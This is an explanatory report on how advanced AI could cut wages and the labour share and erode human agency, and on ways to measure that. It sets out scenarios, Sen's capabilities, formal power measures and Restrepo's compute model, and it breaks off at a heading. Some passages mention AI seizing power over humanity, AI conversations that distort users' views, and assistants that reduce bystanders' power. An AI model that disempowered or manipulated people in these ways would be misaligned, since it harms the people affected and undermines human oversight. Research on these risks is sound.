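# Economic disruption and loss of human agency from advanced AI: the possible harms and how to study them

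## The possible harms and what makes them hard to study

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, design graphics and plan research projects, work that people are also paid to do. If later systems outperform people at most work, employers may need fewer people and pay them less. A few firms or states may come to own and run much of the economy. People may also lose influence over their own lives and over the institutions that govern them. Each of these harms can happen without the others, though writers often discuss them together as AI's economic impact. Researchers know far more about the effects on jobs than about the loss of influence.

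### Harms to employment, economic structure and agency

The easiest harms to picture are lost jobs and lower wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years 2026 to 2030. AI automates a growing share of cognitive work (work that people do mainly by thinking), and workers who lose their jobs must search for new ones in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios show what follows from different assumptions about AI and are not forecasts.

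Workers as a group can also lose ground while the economy booms. Economists track this with the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for work. The rest goes mainly to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) is 32 per cent larger by 2030 in that scenario. Suppose an economy without AI would produce 100 and pay workers 60. With AI, it would produce 132 and pay workers 45 per cent of that, or about 59, so workers together would earn slightly less and the owners of capital would receive the entire gain.

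Harm to economic structure concerns who owns, who competes and who decides. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe one example, a "double harm" that the economists Athey and Morton derived for a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopoly. The AI displaces some of the country's workers, and the monopolist's prices reduce what its people can afford. The country can end up worse off even though the AI makes its firms more productive.

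Human agency is people's ability to form their own aims and bring about what they choose, alone or through institutions. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, describes how citizens across a whole country could lose some of this ability. Societies today depend on workers, who can demand political participation in return for their labour. If AI replaces most of that labour, a society may come to live off AI much as some countries live off a natural resource, and a small elite could keep the revenue. Citizens would still have the vote, but they would have lost the bargaining power their labour gave them. This would be an example of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without any sudden takeover.

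A policy that replaces lost wages may do nothing to restore people's agency. For example, a government could send every household a generous monthly payment but give households no say over whether the payments continue. Jacobs and Imas (2026) allow for this in *Economic Policy for AGI* by judging eleven economic policies on agency and democratic empowerment separately from welfare and resilience. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence guided by more than 100 experts, also treats labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy as separate risks.

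### The technology in question

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and faster. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the definition in Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) as AI that increases growth in total factor productivity by at least three to five times the historical average. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, their 2024 draft of the agenda, also mentions a much higher threshold that some observers use, growth in total output of at least 30 per cent a year.

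These definitions concern effects on the economy, whereas superintelligence refers to the technology itself: AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, usually AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. AI well short of superintelligence could transform the economy if firms adopted it quickly and widely, while a superintelligent system might change little for some years if laboratory experiments, regulatory approval or managers' reluctance to reorganise their firms delayed its effects.

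Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI, measured in operations per second. An AI model is software, so anyone who has the model and enough compute can run many copies of it at once. Compute therefore limits how large an AI workforce can become, and its price helps set the cost of each AI worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in their draft that simple economics suggests that when a machine can do a person's job, the person's wage falls to what the machine costs.

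As of late 2026, AI does a large part of some skilled jobs and makes original contributions to science. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The research group Epoch AI has tested leading models on its staff's regular tasks and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The best two models scored 65 per cent on average in October, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

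Hong, Burnham and Bye also explain why scores on ordinary benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on these tests. Someone assessing economic harm should therefore give more weight to trials on real work than to benchmark scores, though Epoch's tasks come from a single small organisation.

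### An agenda for research, and a conference that assumed the technology exists

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal organised their agenda around nine "Grand Challenges". For each one, the table gives an example question, based on Wladawsky-Berger's summary, and the kind of evidence researchers have used to study it so far.

| Challenge | Example of a question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | What will hold growth back? | Mostly models, with some tests of past data for signs of a growth explosion |
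| Invention and innovation | How far can AI automate scientific discovery? | Mostly models |
| Income distribution | Will AI displace most workers, or will demand for some of them rise? | The most data, on jobs, wages and the tasks AI can do; theory for the long run |
| Decision-making and power | Will one AI system dominate, or will many compete? | Mostly theory |
| Geoeconomics | How will AI change the balance of power among states? | Mostly theory |
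| Information and knowledge | Will AI deepen what people know or flood them with content? | Theory, plus data on how false news spreads online |
| Safety and alignment (making AI behave in line with human values and intentions) | How do the costs of safety compare with the benefits of AI? | Cost-benefit calculations |
| Meaning and well-being | What should people aim for if machines can do essentially all work? | Plentiful data on people without jobs, from economies where most adults still work |
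| Transition | How can societies prepare for sudden mass unemployment? | Scenario models, and some data on which workers could change jobs |

The three authors also organised a conference at Stanford University in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of academic economists. Brynjolfsson opened it by asking participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI already existed, and work out what followed for their own specialities. One description he gave of the technology was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It means millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every field and work 10 to 100 times faster. The conference produced a volume of sixteen studies, with parts on foundations, markets and firms, labour and welfare, information,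 and policy.

This assumption let economists analyse the consequences of the technology without first predicting when it would arrive, which few of them are trained to do. But a result such as "if AI can do all of this work, wages will change in this way" gives no probability that AI will reach that point. It may also be little help in understanding the years before then, when AI can do some jobs and not others.

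Most of the sixteen studies build models or conceptual frameworks. Going by the editors' summaries, the main exception is a chapter by Manning and Aguirre, who used data on American workers to estimate who could adapt to losing a job to AI. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes the wider literature as focused on growth, concentration and distribution. According to the guide for economists, much research treats AI as a question of labour economics, and researchers rarely study how market concentration in AI could turn into political power.

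This is probably because governments already publish regular statistics on jobs and wages but have no comparable series for citizens' influence. If so, the amount of data on a harm is a poor guide to how serious it could be. The nine challenges also include parts of agency under decision-making power, information and well-being but don't list it separately, so each specialist can easily leave it to another.

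Concern among economists has grown faster than the evidence. In July 2026, the agenda's authors and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, released a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. More than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that there were nearly 2,000 signatories two days later. The signatories agreed that the risk deserves preparation but did not agree on a forecast, and Cunningham compared the situation to "driving in the fog".

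Much of the newest research also comes from companies that build AI. Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios through the Anthropic Institute, and Jacobs and Imas work at Google DeepMind. That is no reason to dismiss the work, but an assessor should look for independent checks on its assumptions about how fast AI will improve.

### Why the harms are hard to study

Researchers do not agree on what "agency" means, whereas unemployment has a standard definition (having no job, looking for one and being available to start). Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, use "agency" both for whether people chose to leave work and for whether they avoid long-term dependence on whoever supports them. Ludwig and colleagues, in the NBER volume, are closer to asking whether people's choices match what they would want on reflection. If people come to depend on an AI adviser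 that talks them out of impulsive purchases, their agency increases in Ludwig's sense but decreases in the sense of avoiding dependence, so two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same users.

These harms are also hard to study because the AI that would cause the largest effects does not exist yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept in their draft that relevant historical data are scarce, so they give theory a large role. Data on current AI are of limited help because partial and complete automation can push wages in opposite directions. A tool that does half of a lawyer's tasks may raise the lawyer's pay by making it possible to serve more clients, but a system that does all of them competes with the lawyer directly. An economist who measured the first effect and extended the trend would fail to predict the fall in pay once AI could do the whole job.

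Current data also age quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models have since passed that mark. A study that follows workers for two years will therefore describe the effects of tools that employers have already replaced. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

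The effects also span several academic disciplines, and Chan and colleagues found the evidence on life without work scattered across them. Labour economists forecast which jobs AI will displace but rarely study how the displaced workers fare. Philosophers write about meaning and purpose without using much data on people who do not work. Psychologists and sociologists have those data but tend to review one group at a time, such as the unemployed or the retired.

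The gaps are wider for agency because the causal chains are longer. The guide for economists describes one chain in which AI changes growth, growth changes inequality, inequality changes how people vote, and votes change how politicians regulate AI. An economist can estimate the early links while holding politics constant, and a political scientist can estimate the later ones while holding the economy constant. But if AI changes both at once, combining the two estimates may give a wrong answer even if each is sound.

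### The order of tasks in an assessment

These difficulties suggest that the work has to start with the definition, since every later measurement depends on it. Projection should come last, because it draws on all the earlier steps and is the hardest part to check.

1. Define the outcome precisely enough that two people with the same facts would agree on whether the harm had occurred.
2. Model how AI could produce it, and find out which assumptions drive the result.
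3. Measure what AI has already done to jobs, to markets and to the judgement and skills of its users, compared with what would have happened without it.
4. Test the causal arguments, above all the claim that people lose political influence once nobody needs their labour.
5. Study people who do not work, or who do not have to, such as retirees, lottery winners and the citizens of Gulf states, and note where their situation differs from the one that AI might create.
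6. Choose indicators that would show the harm developing, and track them while there is still time to respond.
7. Project ahead, keeping results that rest on data apart from results that rest on assumptions about future AI.

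## Defining human agency so that its loss can be measured

Agency has two parts, forming one's own aims and being able to carry them out, and a person can lose either without the other. Propaganda can change people's aims without removing any of their options, while prison removes most of a person's options but may leave their aims unchanged. Researchers measuring a loss of agency therefore have to decide whether to study people's aims, their options or both.

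Researchers must also decide whose agency to measure, because this choice can reverse a finding. Suppose AI lets a president govern without civil servants, soldiers or tax-paying workers. A human still runs the state, but almost every citizen has lost influence over it. A study that measured only humanity's control over AI would find no harm, even though citizens had suffered a severe loss of agency.

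### How agency differs from wealth, wellbeing, autonomy and control over AI

Wealth is a poor measure of agency. Winning the lottery usually lets a person do more, because money can buy time, training or a move to another city, but a winner in a country without elections still cannot vote. Agency also depends on who controls the money, and income statistics do not distinguish a secure income from a payment that a government could stop at any time.

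Wellbeing can also be high when agency is low. Someone who depends on a provider for food, housing and entertainment may be happy with the arrangement and report high life satisfaction in a survey. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, sets two conditions for being free to choose between two options. The first is that the person would get either option if they preferred it. Without this condition, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. The second is that getting the preferred option must not depend on anyone's favour, or servants could free themselves by learning to flatter their masters. The contented dependant fails the second condition if the provider can withdraw support at will. An investigator could check both conditions by asking what happened when dependants wanted something the provider opposed, and what would stop the provider from cutting them off. Pettit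 notes that independence from favour comes in degrees, so the second condition can be partly met.

Autonomy, meaning the ability to make up one's own mind, does not guarantee any effect on the world. A voter may study the candidates, vote without pressure and still change nothing. This happens in fair elections, where one vote among millions almost never decides the result, and in sham elections, where the government ignores all the votes. One person's measured influence would be close to zero in both cases, so to tell them apart, the investigator has to treat voters as a group and ask whether the government would have changed if the group had voted differently.

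The last case is a user who always follows an AI's advice, and the advice is always good. The user can switch the system off and so has control over it. But a user who would notice bad advice and one who has lost the skill to judge it would both agree with the AI every time. Pettit allows that people can stay free while leaving decisions to others, provided they would change the arrangement if the results stopped matching their preferences. By that standard only the first of these users keeps their agency, and a study could tell the two apart only by observing how they respond to bad advice.

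Control over AI can also belong to people the public would not choose. A company might control its systems perfectly while its customers and former workers have no say in what the systems do. For this reason, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to preserve human influence.

### Forms of disempowerment

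Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from two meanings of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. From these Bales derives three ways in which humans could be disempowered:

- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Power alone is not enough, since a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent does not dominate the players.
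- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example to obtain food and shelter or form relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humans lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

Bales wrote about AI systems that seize power, but the three forms are also useful for studying slower change. They show why growth in what AI can do is not in itself evidence that humans are losing agency. A researcher who cures a cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients, but one party can dominate only if another is dominated. Bales defines disenfranchisement at the level of the species, so rule by a single human dictator would not count. Someone worried about a small elite holding power needs a definition that applies to individuals.

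Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich.

Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while consumer spending only doubles, from 70 to 140. People can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen to 14 per cent. If AI systems decide how to spend most of the rest, this is relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy so far that households could no longer afford homes and heating.

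Measuring relative and absolute disempowerment requires different data. A fall in consumers' share of total spending can indicate relative disempowerment, but that share also falls when a country invests more, and people may direct that investment through pension funds or elections. To measure absolute disempowerment, investigators should compare incomes with the prices of necessities, because an average price index could mislead if software became almost free while food and rent rose.

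A loss of agency is less serious if people can undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to AI is therefore not permanent disempowerment while people can still overrule or replace the system. If a city lets AI run its administration, an investigator should also record whether the city still has the staff, skills and legal powers to take the work back.

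### Sen's capability approach

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the best-known framework for judging people's lives by what they are able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines capabilities as the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting an education or travelling. Functionings are the capabilities that people have realised. Someone who retired by choice and someone no employer will hire may have the same functioning, being out of work, but different capabilities. Conversion factors are the personal, political and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn resources into a capability. For instance, a car gives little mobility to someone who cannot drive or lives where there are no roads.

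Sen (1985), in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, looked at people from two perspectives. The well-being perspective concerns how well their own lives go, and the agency perspective concerns all the goals they have reason to pursue, including goals that do not benefit them. Sen held that neither perspective can be reduced to the other. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes how he combined this distinction with a second one, between achieving something and being free to achieve it.

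Take a nurse who campaigns to keep a local hospital open. An investigator could ask four things about her:

| | Achievement | Freedom to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Is she healthy? | Could she be healthy if she chose? |
| Agency | Does the hospital stay open? | Could she help keep it open by campaigning? |

An AI-run health service might make the nurse healthier and keep the hospital open, but if nobody who runs the service has to listen to campaigners, she has lost the freedom in the bottom right of the table. Ordinary statistics on health and income would not show this loss.

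The approach is hard to apply because researchers can observe what people do more easily than what they could have done. Researchers also have to decide which capabilities to include and how to weigh them. Two formal measures are meant to avoid that judgement by using only a person's actions, the likely results of those actions and, in one measure, a broad set of possible goals.

### Klyubin's empowerment

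Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues proposed the first measure, empowerment, in 2005. According to *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), empowerment measures how much an agent (a person, animal or robot) can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. The mathematics comes from communication engineering, where the capacity of a telephone line is the most information that a sender can reliably get through it. For empowerment, a person's actions are the signal sent, the outcomes the person can later perceive are the signal received, and the measure is the capacity of the channel between them.

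Capacity is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes a person can choose between. Someone with eight possible actions that each lead to a different outcome has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Someone whose actions all lead to the same outcome has 0 bits. The measure depends on what a person could do, whether or not they do it. Salge and colleagues compare this to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even when they have no wine to open.

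Klyubin's measure requires no list of goals, so an investigator does not have to decide what people should want, but must still choose which outcomes to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future that matter to the agent. If the sensor covered only shopping, measured empowerment could rise in a country where citizens were losing all political influence.

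### Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. They designed their measure as something for AI systems to increase, but researchers could also use it to describe people's situation. The calculation has three steps:

1. List the goals a person might have, each defined as a set of states of the world in which the person would have attained it.
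2. For each goal, estimate C, the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate relies on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes.
3. Raise each C to the power ζ (zeta), add the results and take the logarithm: I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …).

The result, I, is the person's individual power in bits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) presents an earlier version and describes the idea as counting the effective number of goals a person can achieve.

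Suppose a person has eight possible goals and can attain any one of them for certain. Each C is 1, so I = log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as on Klyubin's measure. Now suppose each attempt succeeds only half the time and every failure looks the same. With ζ = 2, each goal contributes ½ × ½ = ¼, so the eight goals add up to 2 and I = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Channel capacity, which is Klyubin's measure, is 1.5 bits, because half the time the outcome shows which goal the person chose, and otherwise it gives no information about the choice. This example ignores the discount for delay. It also does not count failure as a goal, and doing so would make the score somewhat higher, since Heitzig and Potham require the goals to cover every possible state.

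They did not choose the formula arbitrarily. They listed conditions (axioms) that a measure of power should meet and proved that these lead to it. The most important are:

- **Neutrality:** only the chances of success count, not which goals they belong to.
- **Unreachable goals add nothing:** a longer list of impossible dreams does not make anyone more powerful.
- **Reliability:** shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes ζ greater than 1.
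- **Additivity:** power in separate areas of life adds up. Someone who can choose freely among eight jobs and, independently, among four homes has 32 combinations, or 3 + 2 = 5 bits. The logarithm follows from this condition.

The reliability condition is the most open to dispute. With ζ = 2, a person who is certain to attain one goal and has no alternative scores 0 bits, while a person with an even chance at either of two goals scores −1. Measured power would therefore rise if an AI provider replaced a risky choice between two careers with the same guaranteed job for everyone, though some people would call that security rather than agency.

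Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can bring about any of eight outcomes at will scores +3. If chance picks one of the eight and the person has no influence over it, the score is −3.

The two measures can rank the same options in opposite order. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compared two ways a robot could set up a person's surroundings. In the first, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of channel capacity, but the switches have no effect on any of the person's four goals. In the second, the person can attain whichever of the four goals they want, but the channel capacity is only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised channel capacity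 would therefore choose the first setup.

That example was built to show the problem, but the measures also diverge in random environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 simple situations and ranked them within groups of 50. The rankings by channel capacity and by individual power (with ζ = 1) had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The agreement is probably weaker in real life, because in the simulation every outcome was also a possible goal.

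The two measures also disagree because people make errors, which Klyubin's measure in effect assumes they never do. Suppose people are about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. On Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, they then have the most power with 19 options. With a thousand options, they pick the right one only about 2 per cent of the time and score lower than if they had a single option, whereas Klyubin's measure, channel capacity, rises to about 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure is therefore more realistic for studying AI services that offer people a vast number of choices, provided the model of human error is sound.

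### Combining many people's power

An AI system can increase one person's power while reducing another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The assistant reduced the bystander's power in at least 27 per cent of the small worlds they generated, and in far more with some assistant designs. Measuring only the user's power would not have revealed this loss.

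Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores into an aggregate that gives more weight to people with little power:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

Here ξ (xi) sets how strongly the aggregate penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the average is still 3, but P falls to about 0.9. Even unlimited power for the first person could not raise P above 1 while the second person has only 1 bit.

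Under the axioms behind this formula, everyone counts equally, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. Adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, so P would still fall if AI created a new class of billionaires while everyone else lost power.

The protection for the weakest is limited. With ξ = 1, if someone loses their last choice between two options, no gain to one other person with 1 bit can make up for it. But if two others each rise from 1 bit to more than 2 bits, P still rises despite the loss. Preventing gains to a million such people from outweighing the loss would take a ξ of about 20.

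P also depends on population size. If everyone has the same power and ξ = 1, doubling the population lowers P by one bit even though nobody has lost any power. Anyone comparing countries or decades would have to correct for this.

### Objections to the formal measures

The score can depend heavily on which goals are listed. Suppose the list contains 16 goals that a person can attain for certain: choosing a career, influencing an election and buying any of 14 brands of cereal. The score is 4 bits. If AI takes away the first two but the shops now sell 28 brands, the score rises to 4.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in more variations than others and that someone could manipulate the list. They suggest an alternative that needs no list, which is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal, but the score then depends on how finely the modeller divides up the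 world.

The cereal example also shows that people don't value every possible goal. One remedy, which Heitzig and Potham mention as a possible extension, is to weight each goal by the probability that people hold it. But this has the same problem as the example of Pettit's prisoner. If people stop wanting political influence because they no longer expect to have any, the weight of that goal falls and the score no longer reflects the loss. An investigator could instead choose the goals and their weights before AI is introduced, ideally with the people concerned, and keep them constant throughout the study.

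Measuring individual power can miss manipulation. The measure covers all possible goals rather than the ones a person currently has, so an AI can change what someone wants without changing their score. It captures people's ability to bring about what they choose, but not their ability to form their own aims. Bales likewise treats power gained by shaping people's preferences and beliefs as separate from disenfranchisement, though similar to it.

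For that part of agency, an investigator needs something closer to the definition in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses conversations with AI assistants. It calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that a conversation distorts their view of reality or leads them to judgements and actions that are not authentically their own. Under this definition, a conversation can disempower someone without reducing what they are able to do. Applying the definition also requires a judgement about what counts as authentic, which the formal measures avoid.

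Individual power can also be high for someone who depends entirely on a generous provider, because every goal looks attainable if the model predicts that the provider will keep helping. Heitzig and Potham propose assuming a small chance that the AI system fails or turns against people. A researcher could also calculate the score twice, with and without the provider's help. The difference would show how much of a person's power depends on someone else's decision.

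The most practical objection is that nobody can yet calculate individual power for a society. The calculation would require a model of what each person could attain, how they would pursue goals they may not have, and how millions of others would respond. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation to later work and warn that developers might build convenient but inaccurate models of people.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial substitute that uses records of people's interactions with an AI system. It compares how often users reach the goal they pursued with how often they would reach it by chance. Suppose users succeed three times in four, and the average interaction satisfies two of eight listed goals, so the chance rate is one in four. By the formula, the outcomes then contain at least 0.8 bits of information about what users were trying to do.

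However, outcomes can reveal users' goals even when users don't achieve them. In another of their examples, one interface gives users what they want 90 per cent of the time, and a second swaps the results so that nobody gets what they want. In both cases, outcomes reveal 0.9 bits of information about users' goals, so investigators should always report the success rate too. The method also requires knowing what each user was trying to do, and it doesn't cover people who don't use the system.

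### Choosing a definition for a study

No single definition covers every part of agency, so researchers should choose one based on the harm they are studying and the data available. For whole societies, capabilities and shares of economic or political influence are more practical measures than a score in bits. The formal measures are most useful in simulations, where the researcher knows every possible action and outcome.

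| Subject of the study | Suitable definition | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the economy | Relative and absolute disempowerment, from Kulveit and colleagues | Report shares, living standards and differences between people separately |
| People who live without paid work | Sen's capabilities, with Pettit's two conditions | Ask what people could do and who could stop them, as well as how satisfied they are |
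| Elections and government | Influence of citizens as a group | Do not infer a loss from the weakness of a single vote |
| Conversations with AI | Situational disempowerment, from *Who's in Charge?* | Do not infer lost skills from a single conversation |
| Simulated assistants and their effects on several people | Individual and aggregate power, from Heitzig and Potham | Publish the list of goals and repeat the calculation with other lists |
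| How much influence an environment allows, whatever people's goals | Klyubin's empowerment | State which outcomes count |
| Humanity's long-term future | Disenfranchisement, from Bales, with the test of permanence from Sienicki and Sienicki | Check separately whether a few people hold all the remaining influence |

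## Modelling wages and income when machines can do all work

Economic models can show what would happen to people's income if AI took over most human work, and which assumptions the answer depends on, but not whether AI will take over that work. In Pascual Restrepo's model, written for the NBER volume on transformative AI, people still work for pay after AI can do everything they do, but almost all income goes to the owners of computers. Other economists have changed one or two assumptions and built models in which wages rise steadily, wages collapse suddenly, or growth is so slow that few people would notice AI's effect for decades.

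### Wages, the labour share and unemployment

Falling wages, a falling labour share and unemployment are separate harms, and each can occur without the others. Suppose a country's income rises from 100 to 1,000 while workers' total pay rises from 60 to 100. The labour share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, but the average worker earns two-thirds more. If total pay instead fell to 30 with no unemployment, the average worker would earn half as much.

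*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models the harms of a falling labour share and falling wages, and finds that they have different conditions. More AI lowers the labour share whenever AI can substitute for people fairly easily, but it lowers wages only when the two are much closer substitutes. When only the first condition holds, wages rise while the labour share falls. So the marked fall in the American labour share since the 1980s, described in Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), is not evidence that wages fell.

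Most long-run models cannot predict unemployment, because they assume that wages adjust until everyone has work. An assessor should therefore not treat full employment in such a model as a finding. If the model predicts a very low wage, the real result might be unemployment, since the wage could be below the legal minimum or too low to live on.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, divides the economy into many kinds of work. People or computers can do each kind:

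X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work completed, L is the part people do, and Q is the compute assigned to the rest. The number α (alpha) is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. If α is 100, 500 units of compute do the work of five people. If α is infinite, no amount of compute can replace a person.

The model has two premises:

- **AGI arrives.** For every kind of work, α eventually becomes finite and settles at some value.
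- **Compute becomes abundant.** The total is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

Under the first premise, automation is possible but not necessarily cheap. Restrepo applies the premise to physical work by counting energy as part of the compute bundle and assuming that computers can control machines. He also applies it to work that seems to need a human. He argues that a therapist's empathy may be hard to copy, but few patients would insist on a human if the alternative was the combined skill of the world's best therapists, available at any hour. In his view, the human touch makes α high but not infinite. This premise is the easiest for critics to dispute because it concerns what people want as well as what machines can do.

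Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its value does not rise without limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples, though the boundary depends on what people want in the future.

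AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Suppose it did everything except nursing, and nursing was a bottleneck. As compute grew, the economy would produce more of everything else, but the number of nurses would still limit the amount of nursing. Either growth would stop or an extra hour of nursing would become more and more valuable. Since α for nursing is finite, it would eventually be worth moving compute into nursing. This argument does not apply to supplementary work, whose value may never rise enough to justify the compute.

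### What people earn in the model

To see what happens to pay, suppose a clinic needs one unit of diagnosis and one unit of nursing for each treatment. Before AI, ten diagnosticians and ten nurses provide ten treatments. If either group stays at home, the clinic provides none.

Now suppose α is 1 for diagnosis and 3 for nursing. A treatment takes 4 units of compute, so 400 units provide 100 treatments with no staff. If the staff work too, the diagnosticians save 10 units of compute and the nurses save 30, enough for ten more treatments. With 4,000 units of compute, the machines alone provide 1,000 treatments, and the staff still add ten.

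People and machines have stopped multiplying each other's value, and their contributions simply add up. When all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's general formula is:

output = A × (total compute + human compute)

Human compute is the compute it would take to replace everyone, and A is the output from one extra unit of compute, which is ¼ of a treatment in the clinic. The formula holds for two reasons. AI can do every task, so a person who does any task frees compute for wherever it is most useful. The model also assumes constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), so each freed unit adds the same amount however many there are already.

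In a competitive market, employers pay people what they add to output. A nurse therefore earns 3 × ¼ = 0.75 treatments and a diagnostician earns 0.25. A diagnostician who could retrain would become a nurse, because people earn the most by doing whichever of their possible tasks takes the most compute to automate. Their wage would then stay at 0.75 treatments however much compute the clinic buys.

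People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them. If they earned more, employers would save money by automating the work. Such jobs can be stable, but in this version of the model their wages cannot keep rising indefinitely.

The labour share tends to zero because total output keeps growing and wages do not. With 400 units of compute, the clinic's staff earn the equivalent of 10 of its 110 treatments, or 9 per cent. With 4,000 units, they earn the equivalent of 10 of 1,010, or 1 per cent, even though none of them has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

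Wages can grow if AI also does scientific research. Restrepo uses β (beta) to measure how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Suppose compute grows by 30 per cent a year and β is 2. Technology then improves by 30/2 = 15 per cent a year, and output grows by 30 + 15 = 45 per cent. Better technology raises the output from each unit of compute, so by his formula wages also rise by 15 per cent a year. The labour share still tends to zero, because output grows much faster than wages. A growth explosion, in which growth itself speeds up without limit, would need an explosion in compute.

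### Why comparative advantage does not prevent this

A common objection uses the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. By the same logic, AI would be used for the work where its advantage over people is largest, and people would do the rest.

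Restrepo answers with an example in *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his chapter, in which AI makes bread and people make wine. As compute grows, bread becomes abundant and the quantity of wine stays the same. If wine is a bottleneck, its price rises until making it with AI is profitable too. Ricardo's example implies only that at least one country will specialise. A country with enough resources can produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

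People in the clinic who can do both jobs still choose nursing because of comparative advantage. This gives them work but does not guarantee a particular wage. If better algorithms made nursing as easy to automate as diagnosis, a treatment would take 2 units of compute, and nurses would keep their jobs but earn a third less, 0.5 treatments instead of 0.75.

### How far the labour share could fall

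The formula for output also gives an upper limit on the labour share:

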